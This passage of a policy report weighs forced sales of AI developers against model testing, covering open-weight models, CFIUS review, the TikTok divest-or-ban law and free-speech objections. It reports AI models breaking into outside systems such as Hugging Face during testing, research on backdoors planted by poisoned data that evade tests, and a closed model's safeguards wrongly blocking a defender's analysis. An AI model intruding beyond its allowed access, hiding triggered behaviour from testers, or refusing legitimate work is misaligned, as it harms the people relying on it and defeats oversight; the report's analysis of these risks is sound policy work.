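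The definition would miss a developer whose first violation killed hundreds of people, because a single violation would not make it a persistent violator. To stop that developer, the government would need an emergency power closer to the one Amodei has proposed. The definition would also be slow to apply, since three findings, each with a hearing and a deadline, could take years. A developer might release several generations of models before a court could order a sale.

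## The case for regulating models and their use instead of ownership

Both arguments for a forced sale depend on the owner being the problem. Opponents would regulate models or how people use them, without changing who owns the company. Three groups take this view for different reasons. Companies that build on open-weight models want those models to stay available. Some policy specialists want every powerful model to pass safety tests, wherever it comes from. Civil liberties groups distrust any government that can decide who owns a source of information.

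### Keeping open models available

The dispute escalated after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. American officials accused Moonshot of distilling it from Anthropic's Fable 5, which Moonshot denied. They also suggested ways to restrict Chinese models, including an emergency declaration that would limit commercial dealings in them. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* mentions a possible executive order aimed at open models themselves.

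Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, responded with an open letter on July 24. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed it (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google signed over the following weekend even though they mostly sell closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

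Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) begins with an economic argument. A business that can download a good model doesn't have to train its own or pay top prices for routine tasks. It can keep its data on its own machines, and no supplier can lock it in. The signatories expect this to increase competition among cloud providers, chip makers and application companies as well as model developers. Many signatories sell cloud services, chips or applications and gain customers when models are free, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

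Their second argument is about security. Attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. Outsiders can examine an open model and repair its flaws, while a closed model can fail in ways they can't detect. If a handful of companies hold all the most capable models, each company is also a single point of failure for everyone who relies on it. The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban and ask Congress and the administration to fund shared computing, data and testing tools instead. They also want narrow legal remedies for unlawful copying through distillation, without restrictions on ordinary uses of the technique.

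At least one good example supports the security argument. During a test, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with a closed American model, but the model's safeguards misclassified the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then did the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model. A closed developer could fix that problem by giving verified defenders looser safeguards, but no one had done so when Hugging Face needed help.

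The July 24 letter doesn't mention China or forced sales. The newly formed Little Tech Association organised a separate appeal about Chinese models from nearly 200 American startups to President Trump and two senior officials (The Next Web, *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*). The startups asked for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide" (Homeland Security Today, *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*). The government had not enacted a blanket ban by July 28 (TechRepublic, *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*, 2026). Homeland Security issued a narrower order against DeepSeek in July but didn't publish it until October (Nagle, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, 2026).

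Supporters of forced sales can accept most of this. A sale doesn't have to take any model off the market, since the new owner could keep publishing weights. And if it is dangerous to depend on a few suppliers, that should also be true when the suppliers are Chinese. Moonshot's licence already imposes conditions on selling access to Kimi K3 that bind companies with annual revenue above $20 million.

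That reply works only if the sale happens and the buyer keeps the models open. A buyer who has paid billions for a developer has a reason to start charging for its next model. If the owner refuses to sell, the ban that the startups fear takes effect under a divest-or-ban statute.

### Testing every model

Three days after the open letter, Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's position in a post, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He agreed with the letter about competition and customer control but doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing a defence could take years.

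Amodei thinks a ban on American businesses using a model would target the wrong users, because the people who would misuse it are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He worries more that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. That government might train its most dangerous model in secret and give it directly to its army. Neither a ban nor a forced sale of the developer's American business would prevent this. Amodei would instead keep advanced chips out of China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

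*Regulate, Don't Ban* bases its policy on the last of these. Evaluators would test whether each capable model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or escape human control. A model that passed could enter the American market regardless of where it was developed. Tests would continue after release, and the government could withdraw a model if they exposed a flaw. The article leaves open who would run the tests. It mentions a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an industry body like the one that regulates American stockbrokers, and a bill that would have CAISI oversee a network of private auditors. China could hardly call the principle unfair, since it already requires foreign and domestic developers to submit their models for review before offering them to the public.

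Unlike a forced sale, this approach doesn't require the government to find a buyer or to guess what Beijing might order a company to do. It also gives the developer a reason to improve, and Z.ai's results on hijacking suggest that a Chinese developer can. The same rule could stop an American developer from releasing a dangerous model, so testing is an alternative to both uses of forced sales.

Some supporters of more testing would still treat models differently based on their origin. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Just Security's other proposal, CAISI would first test Chinese models and publish the results. NIST would then write voluntary standards, which cloud providers and federal buyers could require in their contracts. An American model could fail these standards as easily as a Chinese one, except where they measure alignment with a foreign adversary's ideology. The last step would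 use Commerce Department powers that depend on a supplier's links to a hostile country. Commerce could ban one company's products, as it did with Kaspersky's, or a category of technology from Chinese or Russian suppliers, as it did with connected vehicles in January 2025.

In *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, Fedasiuk (2026) proposes minimum test scores for any model that American cloud providers distribute. He argues that a general ban on Chinese models would be unenforceable because dozens of sites carry copies, and that it could also cover thousands of derivative models whose makers have no connection to Chinese security services.

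Fedasiuk also gives the best argument against relying on tests. He cites research by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Testers who don't know the trigger may never activate the backdoor, so a compromised model can score well. Supporters of a sale can add that a new owner would at least control what goes into the next model's training data.

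Testing a model also doesn't reveal who can read its users' conversations. Fedasiuk points out that a single request to DeepSeek's servers in China can carry up to 100,000 words of a customer's code and documents. He would require AI services to disclose where they process and store data, and bar federal contractors from using models that process data within an adversary's reach. He admits that disclosure is a weak protection because many customers will choose the cheaper service anyway.

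When a developer keeps breaking safety rules, tests before release can come too late, because a model can do harm during the testing itself. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into outside systems did so while their developers were testing them. According to *Regulate, Don't Ban*, neither company knew about the break-ins until days or weeks afterwards. Rules about release can't fix careless testing, so the government would also need rules for how developers contain unreleased models. If managers kept ignoring those rules, there would again be an argument for removing the managers.

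Testing also requires an agency that works quickly and publishes what it finds. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, according to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, but the Commerce Department then kept the results internal for months. The article puts the cost of a robust testing operation at $60 million a year, far less than the price of almost any AI developer. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls a testing agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, and predicts long queues that would handicap American companies against Chinese ones.

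### The civil liberties objection

A government that can force a sale can influence what a medium carries by deciding who may own it. The Knight First Amendment Institute (2024), a free speech group at Columbia University, made this objection to PAFACA in a Supreme Court brief with PEN America and Free Press. The groups relied on *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Court struck down a law that made Americans notify the post office before they could receive foreign communist propaganda. The Court found that the law burdened people's right to receive ideas, even ideas from a hostile state.

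The brief applies that principle to a sale as well as a ban. TikTok's owner helps choose which videos users see, and a new owner would choose differently. The groups argued that Americans were entitled to hear ByteDance's views from ByteDance, even if an American company held much the same views. They accused the D.C. Circuit of replacing "speculative covert content manipulation" by China with definite, open manipulation by the US government. They proposed dealing with hidden propaganda by requiring platforms to disclose how their algorithms work and letting officials warn the public, and protecting data through a general privacy law.

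History also supported the groups' position. During the Cold War, American officials held up foreign mail that included *Chess for Beginners* and copies of the *Economist*. In 1988 Congress stopped Presidents from using sanctions powers to block imports of publications, films and "other informational materials". Officials who want to use emergency powers against Chinese models would probably have to argue that model weights are not "informational materials".

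Events since the ruling have strengthened the objection. The Supreme Court upheld PAFACA in January 2025, and Trump then told the Attorney General not to enforce it for 75 days. The Knight First Amendment Institute said this left TikTok "entirely dependent on his whims". When Trump approved the outline of a sale that September, Free Press complained in *Trump Clears Path for Political Allies to Buy TikTok* that his supporters controlled several of the likely buyers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that the app could now carry American government propaganda instead of Chinese. Days after the sale closed, some users accused TikTok of suppressing posts about Jeffrey Epstein and about killings by federal agents in Minneapolis, according to PBS News Hour's *TikTok users allege censorship after U.S. ownership change* (2026). These allegations don't establish that the new owners censored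 anyone, but the President did have the power to decide which sale was acceptable, whether or not he abused it.

With AI, the owner's influence is more direct, because the developer trains the system that writes the answers. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that choices about training data, alignment goals and guardrails are editorial decisions, like a newspaper's choice of articles. If so, free speech advocates have reason to object to some model tests as well as to forced divestiture. A government standard that lowers a model's score for repeating Beijing's view of Taiwan is grading opinions, which is arguably worse than the government choosing an owner.

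The strongest answer to the civil liberties groups came from the D.C. Circuit, which held that stopping a hostile state from secretly manipulating public debate protects free speech. The court reasoned that disclosure can't cure manipulation nobody can see, and it called reliance on government warnings naive. This reasoning applies more strongly to chatbots because their slant is harder to spot. Congress could also reduce the President's influence by letting any buyer from outside the adversary countries qualify and by allowing appeals to a court. That would address the fear of political favouritism, but not the claim that Americans have a right to hear the present owner.

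### Where the positions part

The disagreement comes down to eight questions of law and fact:

1. Which AI developers can CFIUS reach? A Chinese developer that built its own business may never have made an American purchase or investment for it to review.
2. Could Congress write a divest-or-ban statute that fits an AI developer? Pressure on app stores and hosting companies may not affect people who run downloaded models themselves.
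3. Does the Constitution allow it? The answer depends partly on whether courts treat a model's weights and answers as speech.
4. Do owners obey orders to sell? A late or partial sale may leave the old owner with much of its influence.
5. Can the developer's home government stop the sale? If Beijing can refuse, an American offer to let the owner sell may amount to a ban.
6. What does a sale change once other people have copies of the weights?
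7. Would an access order do more good? It needs no buyer and no consent from Beijing.
8. Would a new owner make an unsafe developer safer? A buyer may keep the same staff and face the same pressure to release models quickly.

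## Which AI developers US foreign-investment review can reach

CFIUS can reach a Chinese owner only through something the owner has acquired in the United States. Its power comes from Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which Congress enacted in 1988 to let the President investigate and stop foreign takeovers. Section 721 doesn't name AI, so whether it reaches a developer depends mainly on how the developer came under foreign ownership.

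### What counts as a covered transaction

Section 721 applies only to a "covered transaction", which is ordinarily a merger, share purchase or joint venture that could give a foreign person control of a US business. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) defines a US business as any entity engaged in interstate commerce in the United States, whoever controls it. There is no minimum price, and the buyer can be an American company. In January 2026, President Trump ordered HieFo, a California-based chip maker ultimately controlled by a Chinese citizen, to give up assets. HieFo had paid about $2.8 million for them, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. forces divestment by Chinese-owned chip manufacturer*.

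CFIUS can review a foreign purchase of assets if together they make up a US business. In one of the Treasury's examples, a foreign company that buys proprietary software along with customer lists, branding and domain names has bought a US business, but one that buys only the software has not. By the same reasoning, a Chinese company's purchase of a copy of an American developer's weights, without staff or customers, would probably be outside CFIUS's reach, though export controls might stop the sale. Section 721 also covers deals that the parties structure to evade review, which might include buying the weights one month and hiring the whole research team the next.

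CFIUS can review a non-controlling foreign investment only if the US business deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The regulations call such companies TID US businesses. An AI developer could qualify through its technology or its data.

The technology route is uncertain. The U.S. Code defines critical technologies mostly by reference to export control lists, so a model counts only if officials have listed it or the technology behind it. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the Commerce Department's list, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. A company doesn't qualify merely by using a listed technology. In another Treasury example, a manufacturer doesn't become a TID business by buying a critical component and fitting it into an ordinary product.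 A startup that builds an app on someone else's model would be in a similar position.

The developer of a popular chatbot can more easily qualify as a TID business through the data it holds. Financial and health records can count as sensitive data, and a business generally qualifies if it holds such data on more than a million people. The threshold applies to the categories combined, so 400,000 people's financial data and 700,000 people's health data would be enough. A startup with far fewer users can qualify if it tells investors it expects to pass a million within two years. A developer that keeps identifiable conversations about its users' illnesses could therefore be a TID business even if its model is on no export control list.

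### From filing to a presidential order

Most filings are voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026) lists two exceptions. The parties must file if a foreign government is acquiring a substantial interest in a TID business, or if the business makes a critical technology that is subject to export licensing. They can submit either a declaration, usually of no more than five pages, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review.

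During the review, the Director of National Intelligence analyses the threat from the investor. CFIUS considers that threat alongside the American business's vulnerabilities and the consequences for national security. With an AI developer, the threat might be that the investor would pass training methods to a foreign army. The vulnerability might be that a board seat could let the investor learn those methods, and the consequence might be that the army becomes more capable.

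If the review leaves a risk unresolved, CFIUS investigates for up to 45 more days. It also investigates when a foreign government would control the business, unless senior officials decide that the deal won't impair national security. CFIUS can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. The President then has 15 days to decide, so the longest case should take 120 days. It can take much longer, because the parties can withdraw a notice and refile it. Parties withdrew 58 notices during investigations in 2025 and refiled most of them. The deadlines also stop running when CFIUS has no funding, which happened for more than 120 days that year.

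CFIUS can let a risky deal go ahead under a mitigation agreement. For example, it could restrict communications between an investor and the developer's staff, and have outside auditors check compliance. Under Section 721, CFIUS may accept such terms only if it determines that they resolve the security concern, taking into account whether it can verify and enforce them. Officials rejected TikTok's final offer partly because they doubted they could detect a breach. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its staff and partner agencies made 40 site visits that year, according to CFIUS's annual report.

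If no agreement would be adequate and the parties won't abandon the deal, CFIUS can refer it to the President, though this is rare. In 2025, CFIUS received 347 filings and adopted mitigation measures for 25 notices, and parties abandoned seven deals over security concerns. Presidents have prohibited only 11 transactions in the law's history.

The President must then find both that there is a threat and that other laws are too weak to address it. The threat has to come from "a foreign person that would acquire an interest" through the transaction. The President can't rely on the model's danger alone, or on what an American manager might do with it.

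A company could argue that other laws are adequate if, for example, export controls already keep its weights in the country or the Commerce Department could ban its product. It would have to persuade the President, because courts can consider only whether the government's process was fair, not whether the findings are right.

### Why an unfiled deal stays open

Companies have a strong reason to file even when they don't have to. CFIUS clearance gives a deal a "safe harbor", which means the government generally can't review it again unless a party gave false or incomplete information or seriously breached a mitigation agreement. An unfiled deal can remain open to review indefinitely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice’s First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026). For example, the Chinese company Suirui bought Jupiter Systems, an American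 maker of display technology, in 2020 without telling CFIUS. CFIUS asked for a filing in 2024, and Trump ordered a sale in July 2025.

Any member of CFIUS can start a review in the first three years after a deal closes. After that, under the regulation published by FindLaw, only the chairperson, the Treasury Secretary, can start one, after consulting the other members. CFIUS can still ask the parties to file voluntarily. A Chinese company that quietly bought an American AI laboratory in 2021 could therefore still face an order to sell it.

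CFIUS has to find these deals before it can review them. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible unfiled transactions, using tips, news reports, commercial databases and classified reporting. It looked into 90, opened official inquiries into 62 (down from 76 in 2024) and requested filings for nine. A small AI acquisition could escape notice for years, although the HieFo order shows that CFIUS can catch a low-priced deal.

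### Five kinds of foreign involvement

| Case | Can CFIUS reach it? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company bought an American AI company | Yes, unless CFIUS cleared the deal | The buyer gained control of a US business |
| A Chinese investor has a minority stake and board rights in an American developer | Yes, if the developer is a TID business | The board rights, even with a tiny stake |
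| A Gulf sovereign fund has a stake in an American developer | Unclear | The rights that came with the stake |
| A Chinese developer built an American subsidiary from scratch | No | Nobody acquired an existing US business |
| A Chinese developer publishes weights or serves Americans from abroad | No | There is no US business and no acquisition |

A Chinese company that buys an American AI developer can't avoid review by taking a passive role. In the Treasury's examples, a foreign buyer gains control even if it keeps all the American directors or promises not to use its votes for ten years. But CFIUS's power covers only the American business, so it would not extend to a purchase of just the developer's London laboratory.

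If an AI developer is a TID business, CFIUS can review a Chinese investor's stake of only 4 percent when the investor has the right to send an observer to board meetings. The right to nominate a single director can also be enough, as an example in FindLaw's *Covered investment* shows. If the developer isn't a TID business, CFIUS would have to show that the investor could control it, which a single board seat may not prove.

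Whether CFIUS can review an investment also depends on when it was made. Congress extended CFIUS's power to minority stakes in 2018, and the full rules took effect on February 13, 2020. Many older minority investments are out of reach unless they gave the investor control, but an old stake can come within reach if the investor later gains new rights, such as a board seat. In any of these cases, the investor would likely lose its stake or its rights, and the developer would keep its other owners, its managers and its models.

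Gulf sovereign funds have become important backers of American AI. Anthropic, for example, named the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors in its September 2025 funding round. CFIUS can review a fund's stake in a TID business if the fund gets control, a board or observer seat, technical information or a part in sensitive decisions, but it can't review a stake that comes with none of these. Whether CFIUS can review an investment therefore depends on its terms, which outsiders often can't see.

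The Treasury's rule and eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* require a fund to file if it acquires at least 25 percent of the votes in a TID business and a single foreign state holds at least 49 percent of the fund. A small difference in ownership can decide whether a filing is required. Suppose a Gulf state owns 75 percent of a holding company, which owns 51 percent of an investment company. Because the holding company has a majority, the rule treats it as owning all of the investment company, so the state's interest is 75 percent. If the holding company owned 49 percent, the state's interest would be 75 percent of 49 percent, or 36.75 percent, and this rule would not require a filing. CFIUS could still review the deal if it was a covered transaction.

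A foreign fund can also invest in a developer through an American-managed investment fund. It can even sit on that fund's advisory committee without triggering a review, as long as it can't control that fund or see the developer's technical information. eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds* sets out this exception.

Even if CFIUS can review a Gulf stake, the President would need evidence about that investor. The Gulf states aren't foreign adversaries under PAFACA, but CFIUS considers whether an investor has close ties to others, possibly including Chinese companies, who might harm American security. In 2025 CFIUS counted eight filings from the United Arab Emirates for acquisitions of American critical technology companies, the same number as from China. The administration is working on a faster process for investors from allied and partner countries, so it seems more likely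 to negotiate conditions with a Gulf fund than to force it to sell its stake.

Suppose a Chinese developer sets up a company in California, hires engineers, rents computers and launches a chatbot. The new company is a US business, but the developer created it instead of acquiring it. The Treasury calls this a "greenfield" investment and gives it as an example of a deal that CFIUS can't review. According to CustomsMobile, the regulations still contained this exclusion in February 2026.

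The developer would lose some of this protection if it started buying other companies, as ByteDance did with Musical.ly. CFIUS could also review a foreign company's purchase of the California subsidiary. It can review some purchases and leases of land near military bases too, which might stop the developer from building a data centre on a particular site but would not stop it from offering its chatbot.

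The Trump administration wants to close this gap. Its February 2025 investment policy calls for wider powers over greenfield investments in sensitive technologies, including AI, but this would probably require action by Congress, according to Skadden's *‘America First Investment Policy’ Aims To Reshape CFIUS and ‘Reverse CFIUS’* (2025). In April 2025, Senators Bernie Moreno, Elissa Slotkin and Tim Sheehy introduced a bill to make CFIUS review new operations by investors from hostile countries (U.S. Senate's *S. 1388*, 2025). The Senate referred it to the Banking Committee. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service still listed new Chinese operations among the investments that some members of Congress think current law may miss.

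DeepSeek and Moonshot can reach American users without buying or building anything in the United States. In a similar example from the Treasury, a foreign company exports and licenses technology to an American company and provides remote technical support, but has no office, assets or staff in the country. The Treasury does not count that company as a US business. A Chinese developer that publishes weights does even less in the United States, since it may have no dealings with the Americans who download them.

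The answer would probably stay the same if an American cloud company hosted the model. Licensing a model to that company doesn't give the Chinese developer control of the company. If the two formed a joint venture and the American company contributed part of its business, CFIUS could review the venture, but an order would only end the partnership. The Chinese developer would still own its models, and Americans could still download any it had published. The Senate bill wouldn't change this, because the developer would have made no investment in the United States.

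CFIUS's limited reach is a serious problem for supporters of forced sales, because much of the alarm in Congress is about models that Americans download or use from abroad, and those are the hardest for CFIUS to regulate. CFIUS has the strongest powers over a Chinese company that bought an American developer, but that company also had the clearest warning that it might have to sell.

### No power over a domestic owner's conduct

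Section 721 is almost no use for forcing the sale of an American developer that keeps breaking safety rules. CFIUS can act only when there is a foreign investor, and the President's finding must be about what that investor might do. If Americans own a developer that repeatedly lets its models escape, CFIUS cannot open a case, however dangerous the models are.

A foreign shareholder wouldn't give the government much more power to correct the developer's safety failures. Suppose a Gulf fund owned 15 percent of the developer and had a board seat. The President might be able to make the fund sell, but the people responsible for the failures would still be in charge. CFIUS could impose conditions on the deal, such as barring the fund from accessing unreleased weights, but only to reduce risks that arise from the fund's investment. It would have trouble justifying a general requirement for better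 safety tests unless the fund's involvement had made the tests worse.

CFIUS can reopen a deal it had cleared if a developer with a foreign owner seriously breaches a mitigation agreement and no other remedy is adequate. This is the closest the review comes to penalizing bad conduct, and it could end in an order to sell. A regulator could copy this approach for safety agreements with American developers, but Congress would have to pass a different law.

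### Britain and the European Union

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 is broader in several ways. Regulations under the act name AI as one of 17 sensitive areas in which buyers must get approval before acquiring more than 25 percent of a company. British buyers need approval too, and a deal that closes without it is void. The government can also open a review of other deals, generally up to five years after they close, and can order a buyer to sell. In 2022 it ordered the Chinese-owned chip maker Nexperia to sell at least 86 percent of a factory in Wales.

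The British act also covers purchases of assets such as source code, algorithms and trade secrets. The government could therefore review a purchase of model weights alone, which CFIUS probably could not. It can also review the purchase of a foreign company that has no British office but supplies goods or services to people in Britain, so a takeover of DeepSeek could qualify. But the act applies only to acquisitions, so the government could not use it to make DeepSeek's existing owner sell just because British people use its models.

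The European Union leaves these decisions to its member states. Its 2019 screening regulation names AI among the technologies they may consider, but the European Commission can only give an opinion on a deal. National law determines whether a government can undo a completed purchase. Germany, for example, can open a review up to five years after the parties sign, and its rules list certain AI products, including some that could carry out cyberattacks automatically. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a new regulation that would require every member state to screen foreign investments, with AI among the technologies covered. It would still give governments no general power to make a developer's existing owner sell.

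## Whether a divest-or-ban statute would fit an AI developer

PAFACA can apply to a company that has never bought anything in the United States, so it avoids the problem that keeps CFIUS from reaching DeepSeek and Moonshot. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 118-417*, the bill was meant partly to fill this gap in existing law, which did not address a hostile country's control over a company that operates an app.

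But Congress wrote the act for social media, and its definitions fit AI products poorly. A chatbot app may qualify only if its users can see each other's content. A programming interface, which lets other companies' software use a model, probably doesn't qualify on its own, and a file of weights almost certainly doesn't.

### Who counts as adversary-controlled

The 20 percent ownership test is one of three ways a company can count as adversary-controlled under the U.S. Code. A company also counts if it has its headquarters, main place of business or legal registration in an adversary country, or if it takes direction from someone who fits either description.

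DeepSeek and Moonshot count as adversary-controlled because they are based in China. A developer that moves abroad, as Manus did, could still count because of its investors. The act adds stakes together, so an American developer would reach the 20 percent threshold if one Chinese fund held 12 percent and another held 8, even if neither had a board seat and the two had never spoken. This rule is easier to apply than CFIUS's but easier to avoid, since an owner can sell down to 19.9 percent. The government would then have to show that the owner still directed the developer.

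### Which products the act covers

The act already covers one AI developer, ByteDance, because Congress named it. Any website or app that ByteDance operates, including a chatbot, is a "foreign adversary controlled application", regardless of what it does or how many people use it. President Trump's September 2025 order cleared TikTok, Lemon8, CapCut, and anything else the new joint venture operates. Under the act's text, an American app store that carried a ByteDance chatbot that the venture doesn't operate would still be breaking the law.

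Any other company must be a "covered company", and the President must determine that it presents a significant threat to national security. A covered company operates a website or app that meets four conditions:

- Users can create accounts to generate, share and view text, images, videos or similar content.
- It had more than a million monthly active users in at least two of the three months before the President's determination.
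- At least one user can generate or distribute content that other users can view.
- At least one user can view content that other users generated.

A popular chatbot easily meets the size condition. That condition probably counts users worldwide, because Congress limited the penalty clause to users in the United States but put no such limit here. The last two conditions are harder to meet because, in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, nobody else sees the person's question or the model's answer. The answer is content generated by a model, and nothing in the act treats a model as a user. A chatbot that offers only such conversations is therefore outside the definition, regardless of how many Americans use it or how much of their data it sends to China.

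A share button could change the result. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip to Peru and sends a friend a link to the conversation, which the friend opens on the chatbot's website. The friend is reading a question that another user wrote. Arguably the answer is also content that the other user generated, with the chatbot as the tool. Because the conditions require only "1 or more users", it wouldn't matter if hardly anyone used the button. The only exception Congress wrote is for sites whose primary purpose is product, business or travel reviews, not for products in which sharing is a trivial feature.

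The developer could also avoid the act by removing the share button. The act specifies the months in which users are counted but not the date on which features are checked, so a court might have to decide whether a developer that removed sharing after the President's first public notice had acted too late. A video generator built around a public feed couldn't avoid the act as easily.

These conditions apply to the company rather than to each of its products. Once a company qualifies through one app, the definition also covers its other websites and apps. Tencent, which develops AI models, could qualify through its messaging service WeChat, and the same determination would then cover its chatbot. DeepSeek has no social network that would cause its chatbot to be covered this way.

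The act fits programming interfaces less well. If an American company builds a coding tool on Moonshot's interface, programmers use the American company's app, and buying a service from Moonshot doesn't make the American company an affiliate of Moonshot. The act lists only websites and desktop, mobile or "immersive technology" applications, and the interface is not obviously any of these. Its customers also can't see each other's requests.

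A file of weights does nothing until someone loads it into a program. If a hospital downloads DeepSeek's model and builds a tool for its doctors, the hospital operates that tool. To apply the act to the file, officials would probably have to designate DeepSeek's chatbot and then argue that the weights are part of it. The act bars marketplaces from distributing a designated app's source code, which it defines to include "functional content". If that argument succeeded, Hugging Face could not distribute the weights. But the definition begins with "text and other characters", which is an odd description of billions of learned numbers. The ban also concerns marketplaces through which users can access or update the designated app, and downloading the weights does not involve DeepSeek's app.

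| Requirement | Chatbot app | Programming interface | Weights on a hosting site |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a website or application | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| The developer operates it | Yes | Yes | No, whoever runs a copy does |
| It has over a million monthly users | If popular | Unclear whether customers' users count | Nobody can count them |
| Users see each other's content | Only with a sharing feature | No | No |
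| An American company could be liable | App stores, and any American host | Any American host | The hosting site, if the act applied |

### Duties, penalties and delays

Even if a chatbot qualified, the ban would bind only American app stores and hosting companies. Hosting includes cloud computing, file storage and domain name servers, which direct browsers to a website. The act doesn't order internet providers to block anything, and it forbids enforcement against individual users. DeepSeek could disappear from American app stores while its website kept running from servers in China.

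An app store that kept offering a chatbot to two million Americans could owe $10 billion, at the maximum penalty of $5,000 per user. The chatbot's owner must also give users who ask a copy of their account data before the ban starts, or pay up to $500 for each person affected.

This formula would barely work for model weights. A cloud company could serve a million people from one download, and the hosting site would have no record of a researcher who got the file from a colleague.

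The President also can't act quickly. At least 30 days before the determination, he must publish a notice and send Congress a public report with a classified annex and a description of the assets the owner would have to sell. The ban starts 270 days after the determination, and he can extend that period once by up to 90 days. The report therefore comes at least 300 days before the ban, which is longer than Moonshot took to go from Kimi K2 Thinking to Kimi K3. Putting a new model behind the same app wouldn't lift the designation, but anyone who wanted the published weights would have most of a year to download them.

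### What Congress would have to change

The shortest amendment would add DeepSeek or Moonshot to the list that names ByteDance. The statute would then cover the company's own website and app, even if they failed the tests for size and shared content and the President made no determination. It still would not cover the weights, and naming a company raises constitutional questions.

A general law would need a separate category for AI services that omits the user-content conditions. This category could cover any adversary-controlled company whose models answer requests from more than a million people, whether through its own app or other companies' products. Drafters could also start from the 2023 *RESTRICT Act*, which Congress never passed. It defined a "covered holding" as an adversary's controlling stake in certain technology companies, "regardless of how or when" the adversary obtained it.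 A law drafted this way could apply even if the stake was not acquired recently and the company did not run a social network.

To cover weights, Congress would have to name model-hosting sites and cloud providers as intermediaries and decide how to treat derivative models. Banning every derivative would affect developers with no connection to China, but anyone could evade a ban on only the original files by renaming a copy. A rule that covered only derivatives whose makers knew the origin would be fairer, but hard to enforce against people who deliberately avoid finding out. The penalty would also need a new basis, such as a daily fine or a share of revenue.

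PAFACA's divestiture terms would need rewriting too. The President can approve a qualified divestiture only if it precludes "any operational relationship" between the American business and former affiliates under adversary control, including cooperation on a content recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. A chatbot may have no recommendation algorithm, so a law for AI developers should specify whether the buyer may license the seller's next model, employ the seller's engineers under contract or train on its models' outputs. It should also specify whether a sale makes models trained under the old owner lawful. Under Moolenaar's procurement bill, it seems that a sale would not.

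### How the TikTok deadline slipped

The act names TikTok, so better definitions would not have prevented what happened. TikTok took itself offline the evening before the January 19, 2025 deadline, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. Within hours Trump, who was about to take office, promised an extension, and the service came back.

The act allowed one extension of up to 90 days if the President certified to Congress that he had identified a path to a sale, that there was evidence of significant progress, and that binding agreements were in place. Trump instead told the Attorney General not to enforce the law. His first order, on January 20, lasted until April 5. According to the White House, later orders moved the date to June 19, September 17 and December 16, and the September 25 order approving the sale moved it to January 23, 2026, 120 days after that order.

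A pause in enforcement was not enough for the companies facing fines, since a later Attorney General might try to collect them. Attorney General Pam Bondi therefore wrote to the companies that the Justice Department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" over their dealings with TikTok, according to Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok*. Rozenshtein (2025) argued in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* that the department's theory would let a President nullify Congress's foreign affairs powers whenever they were inconvenient. The September order went further and described any attempt by states or private parties to enforce the act as an encroachment on the executive.

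So no company was fined, even though the maximum penalty was about $850 billion, based on TikTok's 170 million American users. The penalty did help bring about a sale, but a year late and on terms the President chose. An American cloud company deciding whether to drop a banned Chinese model would reasonably look for a similar letter before consulting the statute.

### The deal and the algorithm

The sale closed on January 22, 2026. DW reported that under the agreements signed in December, new investors would hold 50 percent of the joint venture, including 15 percent each for Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors would hold 30.1 percent, and ByteDance would hold 19.9 percent.

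That leaves almost no room under the ownership test. If other owners based in adversary countries held even 0.1 percent between them, the combined stake would reach the 20 percent limit. In his order, Trump determined that the combined stake would stay below that limit.

ByteDance also kept a large part of the business, since its own American subsidiaries still run e-commerce, advertising and marketing. Fortune (2026) observed that the result looks a lot like a plan ByteDance proposed years earlier. It also resembles the 2022 offer that officials rejected.

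What happened to the recommendation algorithm is only partly public:

- **Ownership.** ByteDance keeps the full intellectual property rights, according to an internal memo described by Lv (2025), in *ByteDance to Have Largest Single Stake in New TikTok US Security JV*. The January announcement did not make this fully clear, as the consultancy Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) pointed out.
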